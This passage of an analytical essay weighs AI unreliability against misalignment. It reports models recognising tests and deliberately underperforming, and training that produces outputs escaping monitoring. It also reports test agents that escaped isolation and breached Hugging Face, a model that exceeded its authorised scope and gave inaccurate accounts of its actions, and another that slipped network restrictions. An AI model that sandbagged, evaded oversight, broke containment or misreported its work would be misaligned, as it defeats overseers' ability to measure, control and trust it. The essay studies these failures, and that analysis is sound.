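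The researchers measure the proportion of error that is random, which can rise even when both kinds of error are falling, if consistent error falls faster. A more serious limit is that every task had a known correct answer and, in the researchers' view, a well-specified goal. They expect that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the mistaken target more accurately. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that have learned to pass a test by unintended means.

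### When a model can recognize a test

Both kinds of failure are harder to measure if a model behaves differently under test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests and exploit loopholes in them, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. In one example, OpenAI's o3 had information that a high score might lead developers to remove some of its abilities. Its written reasoning included the possibility that the task was a test and the option of deliberately doing badly so that it would be deployed. In other experiments, models scored below their usual level when they had information that a high score would restrict their use.

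A model that gets better at recognizing tests can look safer without behaving any better in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 10% of the tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 9%. If it recognizes 70% of them after further training, the measured rate drops to 3%. The developer would report that the training had removed two-thirds of the problem, although the model would still misbehave 10% of the time with users.

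If the model's written reasoning shows which tests it recognized, the developer can correct the measured rate of misbehaviour. If 30 of 1,000 tests showed misbehaviour, all 30 would come from the 300 that the model took to be real, so the true rate would be 10%. But this works only if the model writes down its suspicion. Bengio and colleagues note that training against such behaviour has reduced it without eliminating it, and can lead models to produce outputs that escape monitoring.

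Tests before release also miss ordinary faults. The 2025 edition warned that some reliability problems appear only in real use, as happened with X-ray models at new hospitals. A model recognising that it is being tested is a worse problem because it biases the results towards apparent safety. On this point the evidence favours the catastrophic-risk framing, under which a test score alone is not enough to show safety.

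### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's incident report describes the tests as routine measurements of hacking ability, run in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's newest models, also took part.

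The agents got out of the isolated environment and coordinated with one another without human direction. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI said the breach had not affected its own customers' data or products.

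OpenAI said the actions were an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. In July it had said that its AI was looking for secret information that would help it cheat. Outside experts disagreed about how much the models were to blame. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in effect that nobody had directed the attack, and called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in such an operation.

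Both descriptions can be true, because there were two failures. The first was an ordinary reliability failure in OpenAI's own controls. The isolation did not hold, and the company did not notice until six days after the break-in ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher traced the agents' probing of Hugging Face back to 13 May, when they had taken over two user accounts. He found no evidence of a breach at that time. OpenAI has acknowledged that "some early signals" should have triggered an earlier response.

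The second failure was in the models' aims. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the agents' coordinated search for ways around the controls was closer to misalignment than to a mistake. OpenAI also drew lessons for alignment, describing reward hacking as a common problem in training and testing, and persistence as a valuable quality that can amplify misalignment.

More reliability of the kind that Rabanser and colleagues measured might not have prevented the breach. In their test of robustness to faults, a good agent responds to a failed tool by trying again or finding another route. But an agent cannot necessarily tell a broken connection from one that someone blocked on purpose, so if training rewards it for getting past broken connections, it may learn to get past blocked ones too. The agents in the breach also kept working towards a narrow goal for days. Their actions poorly match the erratic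 failures that Hägele and colleagues observed, and are much closer to the badly specified goals they named as their exception.

OpenAI contained the agents and could stop its own tests, so the breach was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But in February 2026 they wrote that models had undermined oversight only in rudimentary ways in laboratory settings, and that such attempts usually failed in basic ways or were discovered. Five months later, agents in a real company's test environment evaded real controls and damaged the security of another company. One incident does not establish how often this happens, but the agents were more capable than the assessment implied.

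### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar problem before a release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra that could do complex work with less human help, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done. In some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

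According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline.

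This was a failure under both framings. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is unreliable, and a customer would reject it for that reason alone. Rabanser and colleagues include unauthorized actions in their safety measure, and they mention an earlier case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions. The behaviour also fits misalignment, because the model pursued its task in ways its developer and users had not allowed. The unreliability and the misalignment share a cause if, as Jain suggested, training models to persist makes them less likely to respect limits.

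A more persistent model would probably succeed more consistently and recover better from tool failures, so its overall reliability score in the study by Rabanser and colleagues could rise even as it broke more rules. The study's separate safety score would show the problem, but this would help only if the developer treated that score as a condition for release, as OpenAI apparently did here.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra was not an isolated case. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. It also describes an incident on 20 September in which a different, internal model got around network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15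 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Better monitoring, which is conventional reliability engineering, greatly shortened the time before anyone noticed.

The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra all rely on the same interview and include no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short. To illustrate the kind of decision involved, suppose an old model finishes 800 of 1,000 tasks and exceeds its authority in 10, while a new one finishes 900 and exceeds its authority in 20. The new model is the better choice if the harm from each extra violation is less than the value of ten finished tasks. A company can estimate those rates by testing, but the harm from the worst violation depends on what customers let the agent do.

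According to Bengio and colleagues, the main features of an agent's surroundings that affect how severe a loss of control could be are its access, its permissions and the importance of the systems it works with. A violation by an agent that drafts letters might waste an afternoon, but the same model with the same error rate could cut off a city's power if it were connected to a power company's control systems.
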